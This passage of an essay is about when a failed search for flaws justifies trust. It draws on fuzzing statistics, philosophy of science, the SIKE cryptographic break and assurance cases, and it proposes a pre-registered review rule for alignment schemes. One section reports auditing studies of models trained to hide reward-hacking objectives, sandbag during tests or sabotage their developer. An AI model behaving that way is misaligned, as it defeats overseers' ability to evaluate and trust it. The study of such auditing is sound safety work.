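This is the *Good-Turing estimate*. *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, traces it to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War and needed to estimate the probability of events they had never seen.

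The textbook covers it because software testers have the same need. *Fuzzing* means testing a program by automatically generating huge numbers of inputs and watching for crashes. If a fuzzer runs for a week without a crash, most people would trust the program more, though the run doesn't prove that it has no bugs. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) tried to measure how much more they should trust it. He treats the program as a forest, the test inputs as animals, and the different paths that inputs take through the code as species. Ecologists use the number of rare species in a sample to estimate how many species they haven't seen, and Böhme does the same with rare paths.

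He tested this with AFL, a popular fuzzer, on a library that decodes images. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths and no crashes. Of those paths, 447 had come up only once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 447 in 63.6 million, or 7 in a million. At AFL's speed, that meant a new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had come up just once, and the expected wait for a new path was about 15 minutes.

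Böhme counts a crash as a new species, so the chance that the next input causes the first crash can't be higher than the chance that it does something new. A tester who has seen no crashes can use this to put an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one.

For the same run, with no crashes in 63.6 million inputs, the rule of three gives a bound of about 1 in 21 million, which is 150 times lower than the Good-Turing figure. That bound would be valid if AFL drew every input independently from the same distribution, but AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and alters them to make further inputs. Later inputs can therefore reach code that earlier ones couldn't, and twelve hours without a crash is very little evidence about code that the fuzzer reached a minute ago.

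This feedback also biases the Good-Turing estimate. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimates substantially understate the true risk for fuzzers that use such feedback. The chance of finding a given error rises during the run because the feedback improves the fuzzer's search. An engineer who relied on the standard estimates might stop a run that needed to be orders of magnitude longer. Böhme and colleagues propose estimators that account for this.

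The estimate can also be far too high, as Lee and Böhme (2025) show in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* for estimates that count pieces of code instead of whole paths. In their example, after 99 inputs, only 4 pieces of code have been reached by exactly one input. The hundredth input then enters a rarely used part of the program and runs through about a thousand new pieces in a row. This raises the count of pieces reached by exactly one input to 1,021, and the estimated chance of finding something new from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1.

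The solution is to count the inputs that reached at least one such piece of code. Three of the first 100 inputs did, so the estimate is a sensible 0.03. On eight real programs, the new method's typical error was a fifth as large as Good-Turing's. A tester who waited for the estimated risk to fall below a chosen level would waste about seven times as long with Good-Turing. Someone who counts failure stories could make the same mistake if a breaker writes up one new idea as ten related flaws.

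Böhme also estimates how many paths are still missing. He uses a formula from ecology, f₁² ÷ 2f₂, where f₁ is the number of paths seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. In the run on the image library, this gave about 1,430 missing paths after 12 hours. Over the rest of the week the fuzzer found only about 450 more, and by the end the estimate of paths still missing was 16. The early estimate was apparently about three times the true number.

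Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, write that estimators of this kind tend instead to give totals that are too low. This is hard to confirm because nobody knows how much of a real program's code is reachable. In February 2026, before they had any results, they published a plan to test the estimators on artificial programs in which all the code is known to be reachable. So even in fuzzing, where testers can run a billion trials in a week and check every result automatically, researchers are still working out how far to trust these estimates.

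The estimates also apply only to what a particular search could have found. Böhme notes that his claims hold only for inputs that AFL can generate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the corresponding guarantee to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. A better-equipped attacker may find a vulnerability immediately.

Reports from breakers raise a further problem because invented flaws tend to be unique. If ten spurious reports, all different, are added to the 40 in the original example, 14 of the 50 describe something seen only once, and the estimate rises from 10 to 28 per cent. This may be a good forecast of how often the next report will be new, but most of the new reports will be spurious, so it is a poor forecast of how often the project will learn about a real flaw.

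A low estimate also doesn't show that the remaining flaws are few or minor. A flaw that one reviewer in a thousand would notice adds only 0.1 percentage points to the chance that the next report is new, even if it is the worst flaw in the scheme. If all 40 reports describe the same popular objection, the estimate is zero, but this may only be because the reviewers have read the same blog posts.

### When nobody can think of an alternative

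Scientists sometimes trust a theory partly because they have looked hard for another one and failed. Particle physicists were very confident in the Higgs mechanism, which explains how certain particles get their mass, decades before an experiment found the Higgs particle. They believed nothing else could account for their data. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) asks whether failing to find an alternative can be evidence for a theory, given that the failure isn't an observation of anything the theory describes.

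They argue that failing to find alternatives to a theory can support it, because the failure is evidence about how many alternatives exist. Their argument has five premises. Here, a theory is "right" if it agrees with all past and future observations.

1. If we already knew how many alternatives exist, learning that nobody had found one wouldn't change our view of whether the theory is right.
2. The number of alternatives is independent of how hard they are to find, which depends on things like the difficulty of the problem and the cleverness of the scientists.
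3. Having more alternatives never makes it more likely that scientists find none, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. Having more alternatives never makes it more likely that the theory is right.
5. We aren't certain how many alternatives there are, and for at least two of the possible numbers, the smaller one makes it strictly more likely both that the theory is right and, at some level of difficulty, that scientists find nothing.

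So failing to find an alternative raises the probability that the theory is right. Dawid and colleagues prove that this holds even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it.

The argument transfers to alignment schemes if we replace "alternatives to the theory" with "real flaws in the scheme" and "the theory is right" with "the scheme is sound". Two of the premises then become trivial. A scheme is sound exactly when it has no flaws, so the number of flaws determines whether it is sound (premise 1), and more flaws can't make soundness more likely (premise 4). The last premise only requires that the scheme might be sound, that it might not be, and that the search had some chance of finding a flaw.

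The premise most likely to fail is the second. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, singles it out and proves a more general version of the theorem. For alignment schemes, a vague proposal is probably more likely than a precise one to contain a flaw, and it is also harder to attack. Combined with spurious stories, this can even make silence a bad sign. Suppose half of all proposals are precise and half are vague:

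| | Precise proposals | Vague proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are sound | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that breakers find a story if the proposal is flawed | 90% | 20% |
| Chance that breakers find a story if the proposal is sound | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that the proposal is sound, if breakers find nothing | 80% | 11% |

In this invented example, 30 per cent of all proposals are sound, but only 27 per cent of those that breakers fail to break are, because most of the survivors are vague. A reader who knows only that a scheme survived should therefore trust it slightly less than before, but much more if they also know that it is precise. Before drawing conclusions from a failed search, a reader should check whether the proposal said enough for anyone to attack it.

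Dawid and colleagues themselves point out another difficulty, which is that a failed search is also evidence that the problem is too hard for the people searching. Suppose a scheme has an 80 per cent chance of being flawed, and there is a separate 30 per cent chance that the breakers lack the ideas needed to see its flaws. Breakers with the right ideas find a flaw in 90 per cent of flawed schemes, those without them do so in 5 per cent, and for simplicity nobody tells spurious stories. If the breakers find nothing, the chance that the scheme is sound rises from 20 to 41 per cent, and the chance that they lacked the right ideas rises from 30 to 60 per cent. A builder will naturally pay more attention to the first change.

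Philosophers disagree about how much the theorem achieves. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that it can't convince anyone who doesn't already accept that something other than data about a theory's subject can support the theory. This objection matters less for alignment, where few people would deny that a thorough search for flaws could in principle be informative. More worryingly, Tushar Menon objects that the support is significant only if one starts with implausible beliefs about the number of alternatives. Dawid's reply, *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, defends these beliefs as plausible in a *successful* research field.

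The reply depends on a record of success. If physicists have repeatedly found theories that went on to make correct predictions, those theories probably had few alternatives, and perhaps the next one also has few. Dawid and colleagues admit that philosophy has no such record, since nobody tests philosophical theories by experiment, so nobody knows how strong the argument is there. Schemes for aligning systems more capable than people also lack a record, because nobody has yet used one on such a system and seen whether the reviewers had missed something.

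### Theories that nobody had thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks the history of science gives us reason to distrust failed searches. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence about as well as the ones they accepted, and that later scientists came to prefer. He calls this the *problem of unconceived alternatives*. In one of his examples, Charles Darwin explained heredity by proposing that the parts of a parent's body shed tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the child. Darwin doesn't seem to have considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too, and that we shouldn't believe their most fundamental theories.

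Mizrahi's *The Problem of Unconceived Objections* applies Stanford's argument to philosophy, which gives an even closer parallel to failure stories. Philosophers often defend a claim by listing objections and answering each one, but others have often found serious objections that the author missed. Many philosophers thought knowledge was justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. If you look at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, you may have a justified true belief about the time, but most people would say you don't know it. Mizrahi infers that today's philosophical theories probably face serious objections that nobody has thought of yet.

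He then draws a stronger conclusion, that answering objections to a claim is no evidence at all for it. He compares it to drawing a ball from an urn and replacing it with another of the same colour, which leaves the chance of drawing red unchanged. In his view, there is always another objection, however many a philosopher has answered.

This goes too far, because Mizrahi concludes from history only that another serious objection probably exists. In his urn comparison he writes that another one always exists, and if that were certain, no evidence could help the theory. If it is only probable, a theory without serious objections is more likely to survive ten attempts to find one than a theory with several, so surviving them is some evidence. Mizrahi would be right if the ten objections were so weak that any theory could answer them, which is a danger when authors choose which objections to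 answer.

The historical record also has a selection effect, because Mizrahi's examples are all theories that somebody later found a serious objection to. To learn how often philosophers miss a serious objection, we would also need to count the theories that held up, and these rarely make good examples. Stanford's record has a similar weakness, and it can also be hard to decide what belongs in it. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* argues that nobody has clearly defined which unconceived alternatives are "relevant". It is similarly hard to decide whether a failure story is plausible enough to count.

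Even so, Stanford's argument is compatible with Dawid and colleagues' theorem. If the theorem's premises hold, silence is *some* evidence of soundness, but how much depends on the search's detection power. If detection power is 80 per cent, silence lowers a reader's probability of a flaw from 50 to 17 per cent. If it is 20 per cent, the probability falls only to 44 per cent. Stanford's historical examples suggest that detection power can be low even when capable people search by thinking for decades, but they don't show what it is for alignment schemes.

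### Which estimates can breakers use?

The rule of three is of little use for failure stories themselves. It is more useful after a breaker has turned a story into an experiment, because the tester can then choose cases at random and say what they represent. For instance, a story about a reporter that misleads people could be tested with 300 randomly chosen questions. If the test found no failures, the rule would bound that model's failure rate on questions of that kind, but reviewers would still have to argue about other questions and later models.

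Capture-recapture and Good-Turing estimates are better evidence that many flaws remain than that few do. If two breakers work separately and their lists barely overlap after reviewers remove the stories that fail a careful check, there are probably many more flaws to find, unless the breakers deliberately looked in different places. The same is true if most of the flaws in a large set of checked reports turned up only once. Dependence between breakers usually makes these estimates too low, so a high estimate is hard to dismiss once the spurious stories are gone.

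A low estimate of how many flaws remain is much harder to trust than a high one, because breakers' findings overlap heavily both when they have found nearly everything and when they all think alike. Choosing breakers with very different backgrounds helps somewhat. If a cryptographer and a machine-learning engineer independently find the same nine flaws, their agreement is better evidence that few remain than agreement between two students of the same supervisor. They may also find different flaws because they know different things, which would make the estimate too high, but an overestimate is usually safer for someone deciding whether to rely on a scheme.

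The no-alternatives argument carries over best to a search that found nothing, since it doesn't require random or independent attempts. It shows which way a reader should update, provided that the proposal was precise enough to attack and the breakers had some chance of seeing its flaws. How much to update depends on how many flaws similar breakers miss, which can't be learned from the record of the failed search.

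## Which rules for ending a search hold up?

A search is *exhausted* when it has gone far enough that, for a stated purpose, people can rely on its failure to find anything. A search long enough to justify a small experiment may be much too short to justify a system that millions of people depend on. Researchers, engineers and standards bodies have used several rules for ending a search. Most guard mainly against stopping too early, and all leave some room for a person to steer the search toward the answer they want.

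### Christiano's two end points

Christiano doesn't expect anyone to prove that an alignment scheme is safe. At best, he expects persuasive arguments, backed by "some years of trying-and-failing" to break the scheme on paper. Researchers should then implement and test the scheme, and he thinks experiments could still turn up failures that nobody anticipated. The search on paper therefore ends when testing can take over, so finding no failures on paper doesn't have to justify relying on the scheme.

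His other end point is a general story about why every scheme fails. Christiano and colleagues had similar end points in mind for the SmartVault problem. They hoped to find either a strategy that appears to work on paper, or a test case that defeats every strategy they can think of and makes them doubt that the problem has a solution.

Christiano and colleagues planned to work towards a successful strategy in stages. The builder starts with a few very simple cases, such as Bayes nets or a predictor that reasons by deduction from axioms. Once a strategy handles those, the breaker adds complications, and the rounds continue until it is really hard to think of a counterexample. Messier systems and experiments come later. They also thought they might reach a stage with no clear counterexamples, only debatable ones where nobody can say whether the model's answer was a mistake, and they would already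 consider that very promising.

Requiring years of failed attempts to find a failure story guards against stopping too early, but a breaker with low standards could keep the search going forever, because a single spurious story, if accepted, sends the builder back to work. The general story lets both players stop when failure stories keep coming, and it is harder to fake because the breaker has to explain all the failures at once.

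"Trying hard" has no unit, so a builder could count years in which hardly anyone looked for failure stories. A builder could also misuse Christiano's practice of adding explicit assumptions by adding enough to discard every story. A breaker could present a long list of separate failures as if it were a general explanation.

In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that within a year they would make significant progress towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. The Alignment Research Center has since reorganised its work, and neither seems to have happened. A search can end because the searchers turn to something else, and a lack of new failure stories after that is not evidence about any scheme.

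### Three abuse stories for every feature

A quota at least specifies a number. *Security Mindset*, an essay by someone who has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, describes a quota for software development. Developers often plan their work as "user stories", short descriptions of something a user wants to do. The writer asked for at least three "abuser stories" to go with each. For an online shop, a developer might ask what happens if someone orders 2⁶⁴ + 1 items, tries to pay −$100, or types program code into the order details.

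The quota makes developers look for misuse when they otherwise might not have. But meeting the quota isn't evidence of a flaw. A team that has to write three abuser stories will write three whether the feature is safe or dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The evidence comes from testing the stories. A team in a hurry can also meet the quota with three easy stories, or three versions of the same one.

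The practitioner warns alignment researchers not to stop at the first three examples they can imagine, and recommends collecting examples long after more seem useful. One organisation hired the practitioner every year to test its website, and every year the site had the same flaw, which let attackers insert code into its pages. The organisation kept writing filters to block the latest attack instead of fixing how its pages displayed what users typed. According to the essay, the software industry needed many such examples before people understood the proper fix. A builder who patches a scheme after each counterexample may be in the same position, and more failure stories could help them find the underlying problem even when the scheme is already known to be broken.

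Automated breakers make it easy to meet a quota of thousands of attempts, but the attempts may become more alike. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes three runs of an automated attacker that adapted over successive rounds. By round 12, its attacks on any one behaviour were 37 to 39 per cent less varied, as measured by the numerical distance between them. Some of the decline came from changes in the attacks' length, and it may be exaggerated because each run ended once variety had fallen by a certain amount. Still, attempts from late rounds should probably count for less than the same number from early ones.

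A fixed list of tests has a different weakness, because earlier results can't change which tests come next. The system in *CART* (2026) uses the result of each test to choose the next. For every AI system where the comparison was possible, it found more failures than replaying a fixed list did. According to the paper, these results don't estimate how often the systems would fail in real use.

### Eleven years of public attack

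Cryptographers publish their designs, invite everyone to break them, and trust a design more the longer it survives. SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, shows how badly this can go wrong. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers and based it on SIDH, a method from 2011.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a contest for such methods in December 2016. SIKE got through three rounds of public review and advanced to a fourth on 5 July 2022. At the end of that month, Castryck and Decru posted *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, which broke it. They reported that a single processor core recovered a key in about 62 minutes at SIKE's lowest security level and in 20 hours and 37 minutes at its highest. In their finished paper, they cut the time for the lowest level to about ten minutes. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru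 attack on SIKE SIDH*, noted that the attack could also solve Microsoft's smaller $50,000 challenge in under five minutes.

The secret in SIKE is a map from one elliptic curve, a kind of curve that cryptographers often use, to another. The public key reveals the second curve, and also where the map sends certain points on the first. The other party needs those points to complete the exchange. In outline, the attack uses them as follows:

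1. Guess the first small piece of the secret map.
2. Use the published points to glue two curves together into a more complicated object, and follow a chain of calculations from there.
3. If the guess was right, the object splits into two curves again at the last step, by a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. After a wrong guess, this almost never happens.
4. Keep the right guess and go on to the next piece.

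The attacker can therefore find the key a digit or two at a time instead of guessing all of it at once. The key for the highest security level has 239 digits in base three. The first six took about 14 hours to find, and the remaining 233 took less than seven hours.

The theorem was 25 years old, but earlier attackers hadn't thought to use it. There had been warning signs, however. In a 2023 talk, Castryck and Decru listed several earlier, weaker attacks. One already exploited the published points, but it worked only on "unbalanced" versions of SIDH, whose settings differ from SIKE's. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale were also pursuing related ideas when Castryck and Decru posted their attack. A record of the partial attacks, unlike a count of years, might have revealed that attackers were getting closer.

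Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's project, took the more favourable view that the break showed public review working as intended, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Moody*. This is fair, because NIST had kept SIKE as an alternate that needed more study and hadn't made it a standard. NIST's *Round 4 Submissions* page now carries a statement from SIKE's team that nobody should use the scheme. But NIST was still considering SIKE for standardisation when the attack appeared, and someone could have had the same idea a few years later, when SIKE might already have been a standard.

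Even taken at face value, eleven years without a full break is weak evidence. If we treat each year as an independent trial, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of a break in the next year is about 24 per cent. For the McEliece system, which dates from 1978 and has had only minor setbacks, the bound is about 6 per cent.

A scheme's long record of surviving attacks can also lose value even if nobody breaks the scheme. In *Status Report on the Fourth Round*, Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025) explain that confidence in McEliece rests mostly on its long survival. They remain confident in it and write that new techniques for attacking related problems are far from threatening the versions in the contest, but that these techniques "somewhat weaken" the argument from its history.

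This rule, like Christiano's, guards against stopping too early. Cryptographers have less need to guard against spurious stories, since anyone can run an attack and see whether it recovers the key. People could abuse the rule by redesigning a scheme and still claiming its original age. NIST limited this by allowing only minor changes in the fourth round. It also looked for candidates that relied on different mathematical assumptions from the method it had already chosen, so that one breakthrough wouldn't break them all. Alignment researchers could copy both precautions. But far fewer people attack any particular alignment scheme, so surviving for a year is weaker evidence that the scheme is sound.

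Paying people to look helps to some extent. *Security Mindset* suggests that a very large unclaimed bounty is some evidence that there is nothing to find. Microsoft's $50,000 bounty went unclaimed until somebody had the right idea, so the strength of this evidence depends on whether the bounty attracts people who might have that idea.

### Planting flaws to see who finds them

None of these rules measures how good the searchers are. One way to measure this is to plant known flaws and count how many the searchers find. AI developers have started doing this by training models to have a hidden fault and asking auditors to find it.

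*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, an "auditing game" that Anthropic researchers published in 2025. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored it, and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three found the objective, and the fourth was the only team without access to the model's internals and training data. With only four teams, the result is consistent with any detection power from about 19 to 99 per cent.

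That game had no sound models, so it couldn't reveal how often the teams would have raised a false alarm. A later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), did include sound models. One team trained five models. Some were *sandbaggers*, which hid their abilities during tests, and others were honest models with odd but harmless habits. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 per cent to each sandbagger and no more than 50 per cent to each honest model, and present evidence that a referee could follow.

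Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit on models that tried to sabotage the company but had not been trained to hide it. Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test on 56 models, each of which had one of 14 hidden behaviours and had learned not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated each model in repeated runs. It made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour in each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

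| Exercise | Hidden flaws found | Sound models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 game | by 3 of 4 teams | none included |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, ordinary chat only | in 35.5% of runs | none included |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best extra tool | in 58.0% of runs | none included |

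In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the team flagged half of the sandbagging models and all of the others. Taken literally, this gives a flag a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which makes it slight evidence that a model was not sandbagging. In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It identified a sandbagger it had missed, but classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and so few models can't establish detection rates. But if the game had contained only sandbaggers, the team would have seemed to catch half of them, and nobody would have learned that its flags were unreliable.

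The easiest way for a lab to game a planted-flaw test is to plant the kinds of flaw its auditors handle best. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in some models by training them on documents that described the behaviour, and in others by training them on examples of it. They also used a weaker and a stronger method to teach the models not to confess. The auditors' success rate, averaged over tools, was 51.3 per cent for models with document training and the weaker method, but only 22.2 per cent for those with example training and the stronger one.

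An average hit rate can also hide flaws that a particular search rarely finds. If each run independently had a 35.5 per cent chance of success, five runs would find a behaviour 89 per cent of the time. But one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation, turned up in only 1 of 16 ordinary runs on one set of models. At that rate, five runs would find it about 28 per cent of the time. With other tools, the agent found the same behaviour in up to 15 of 16 runs, so changing the method helped much more than repeating it would have.

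These planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training for one narrow behaviour tends to change a small, recognisable part of a model. Schemes on paper have a similar problem, because if a referee removes a safeguard that a proposal needs, breakers might notice the gap more easily than a builder's honest mistake. Mistakes from real proposals would be better tests, provided the breakers haven't already read about them.

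### Doubts that would change the decision

Engineers who have to show that a train or a reactor is safe often write an *assurance case*, a structured argument from evidence to that claim. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby adopt *indefeasibility* as a criterion for such arguments. An argument is indefeasible when no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. A *defeater* is a doubt or objection that would undermine the argument.

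Engineers can't claim this without a comprehensive search for defeaters, and Bloomfield and Rushby want them to document the search as part of the case. They recommend writing a "countercase", which argues that the system is *not* safe. A builder who writes one has to take the breaker's role for a while, much as participants in the experiments on explanation had to explain a second outcome.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a failure story. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If a builder says that a reporter answered 10,000 questions honestly, a breaker could undercut this by pointing out that nobody had tried to fool the people who wrote the answers. Breakers may neglect such objections because they don't end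 in a disaster, but these objections can be just as important to the decision.

Unlike the other rules, indefeasibility guards against both errors. It prevents the builder from stopping before searching widely, and the breaker from prolonging the review with doubts that wouldn't affect what anyone does. Bloomfield and Rushby say they want to avoid the excessive conservatism that leads people to reject good systems.

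*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the approach to arguments that the most advanced AI systems are safe enough. It adopts Bloomfield and Rushby's three kinds of leftover doubt: doubt about whether the conclusion follows, about the quality of the evidence, and about steps that are valid in form but unsound in the particular case. It also considers doubts about matters outside developers' control, such as how the system will behave if its environment differs from the one they assumed. Developers can partly manage these doubts by monitoring the system after release, so they can end the search and still watch for some of what it might have missed.

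The weak point is the word "credible". In early 2022, someone writing an assurance case for SIKE could have listed the doubt that its published points might help an attacker, and answered, correctly, that the known attack using those points didn't work at SIKE's settings. Many experts might have considered the doubt closed. Builders who want to proceed will find it easy to call a doubt not credible, so somebody else should make that judgment.

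### A stopping rule written in advance

It is harder to bend a rule that everyone accepted before they knew how the search would turn out. Suppose a lab wants to try a scheme for training an honest reporter, in a pilot where engineers recheck every answer. The lab thinks the scheme is 50 per cent likely to be flawed and will run the pilot if the review brings this down to 20 per cent. Silence therefore needs a likelihood ratio of 0.25 or less. Before anyone attacks the scheme, the builder, the breakers and an independent referee agree to the following:

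1. Three teams each spend 20 hours on the scheme, no more and no less, and log every attempt. Variations on one idea count as a single attempt.
2. The teams come from different fields, include none of the builder's colleagues, and don't talk to one another until they have handed in their findings.
3. The referee mixes the scheme with ten proposals that have planted flaws and five that mathematicians have proved sound for some easier problem. The teams spend the same time on each. Together they must find at least nine of the ten flaws, and the referee must accept no more than one story against the five sound proposals.
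4. A story counts if it describes the bad model, names the circumstances in which it fails, and explains why training would produce it. It must also survive three requests for detail, which the referee chooses.
5. The review reopens if someone submits a story that meets this standard, if the builder changes the scheme, if the lab wants to use it for something riskier or on a more capable model, or if a partial attack succeeds against a closely related scheme.

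Finding nine of ten planted flaws is only just enough for the lab. If every hit rate seemed equally likely beforehand, nine hits in ten tries give an expected miss rate of 1 in 6. The lab guesses that teams miss real flaws one and a half times as often as planted ones, which raises the rate to 1 in 4, exactly the ratio it needs. With eight hits, a search that found nothing would lower the chance of a flaw only to 27 per cent. With the 58 per cent hit rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*, the chance would still be 30 per cent, even without an allowance for planted flaws being easier to find.

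The review takes 960 hours, and the teams spend 900 of them on proposals whose quality the referee already knows. That is a lot of time for a small pilot, though the lab could spread it over several real schemes by reviewing them in the same batch.

If some of the breakers are AI models, the rule about independence should also require the lab to use a different model from the one under test to propose attacks. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) reports that a model under test can accurately diagnose why an attack on it failed and still fail to turn that diagnosis into a stronger attack. A model that proposes the attacks on itself may therefore look more robust than it is.

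The standard a failure story must meet has to be written down before the search because it can change the result. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 papers that describe attacks on language models and finds that researchers often adopt their criteria for success from earlier work without stating them. It also applies eight ways of judging harm to the same model outputs. The choice of method affected the measured success rates and, in one comparison, which of two models seemed more robust. The comparison relied on one person's labels and two models, but it shows how much freedom people have if they can choose the standard afterwards.

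Suppose the teams find nothing wrong with the scheme and meet the third condition with nine hits. Six weeks later, a critic sends in Shah's template with the blanks empty. The submission doesn't reopen the review, because it names no circumstance and no bad model. It also shouldn't change the lab's estimate, since the remaining 20 per cent already accounts for the chance that the teams missed something.

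The referee should still reply and ask which circumstance the critic has in mind. Suppose the critic answers that the reporter learned from engineers who never saw code with timing errors, and that imitating those engineers would score as well in training as honest answers. The referee can then ask whether the training set lacked such code, and whether an honest reporter would have scored any better. If the story holds up under three questions like these, the review reopens, even if the story came late or the critic's first version was vague.

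The critic may also keep rewriting the story until the referee accepts a version. Each rewrite counts as another attempt, so the log should include every version. A story that took many rewrites should also have to pass a check the referee hasn't used before, such as an experiment on a small model.
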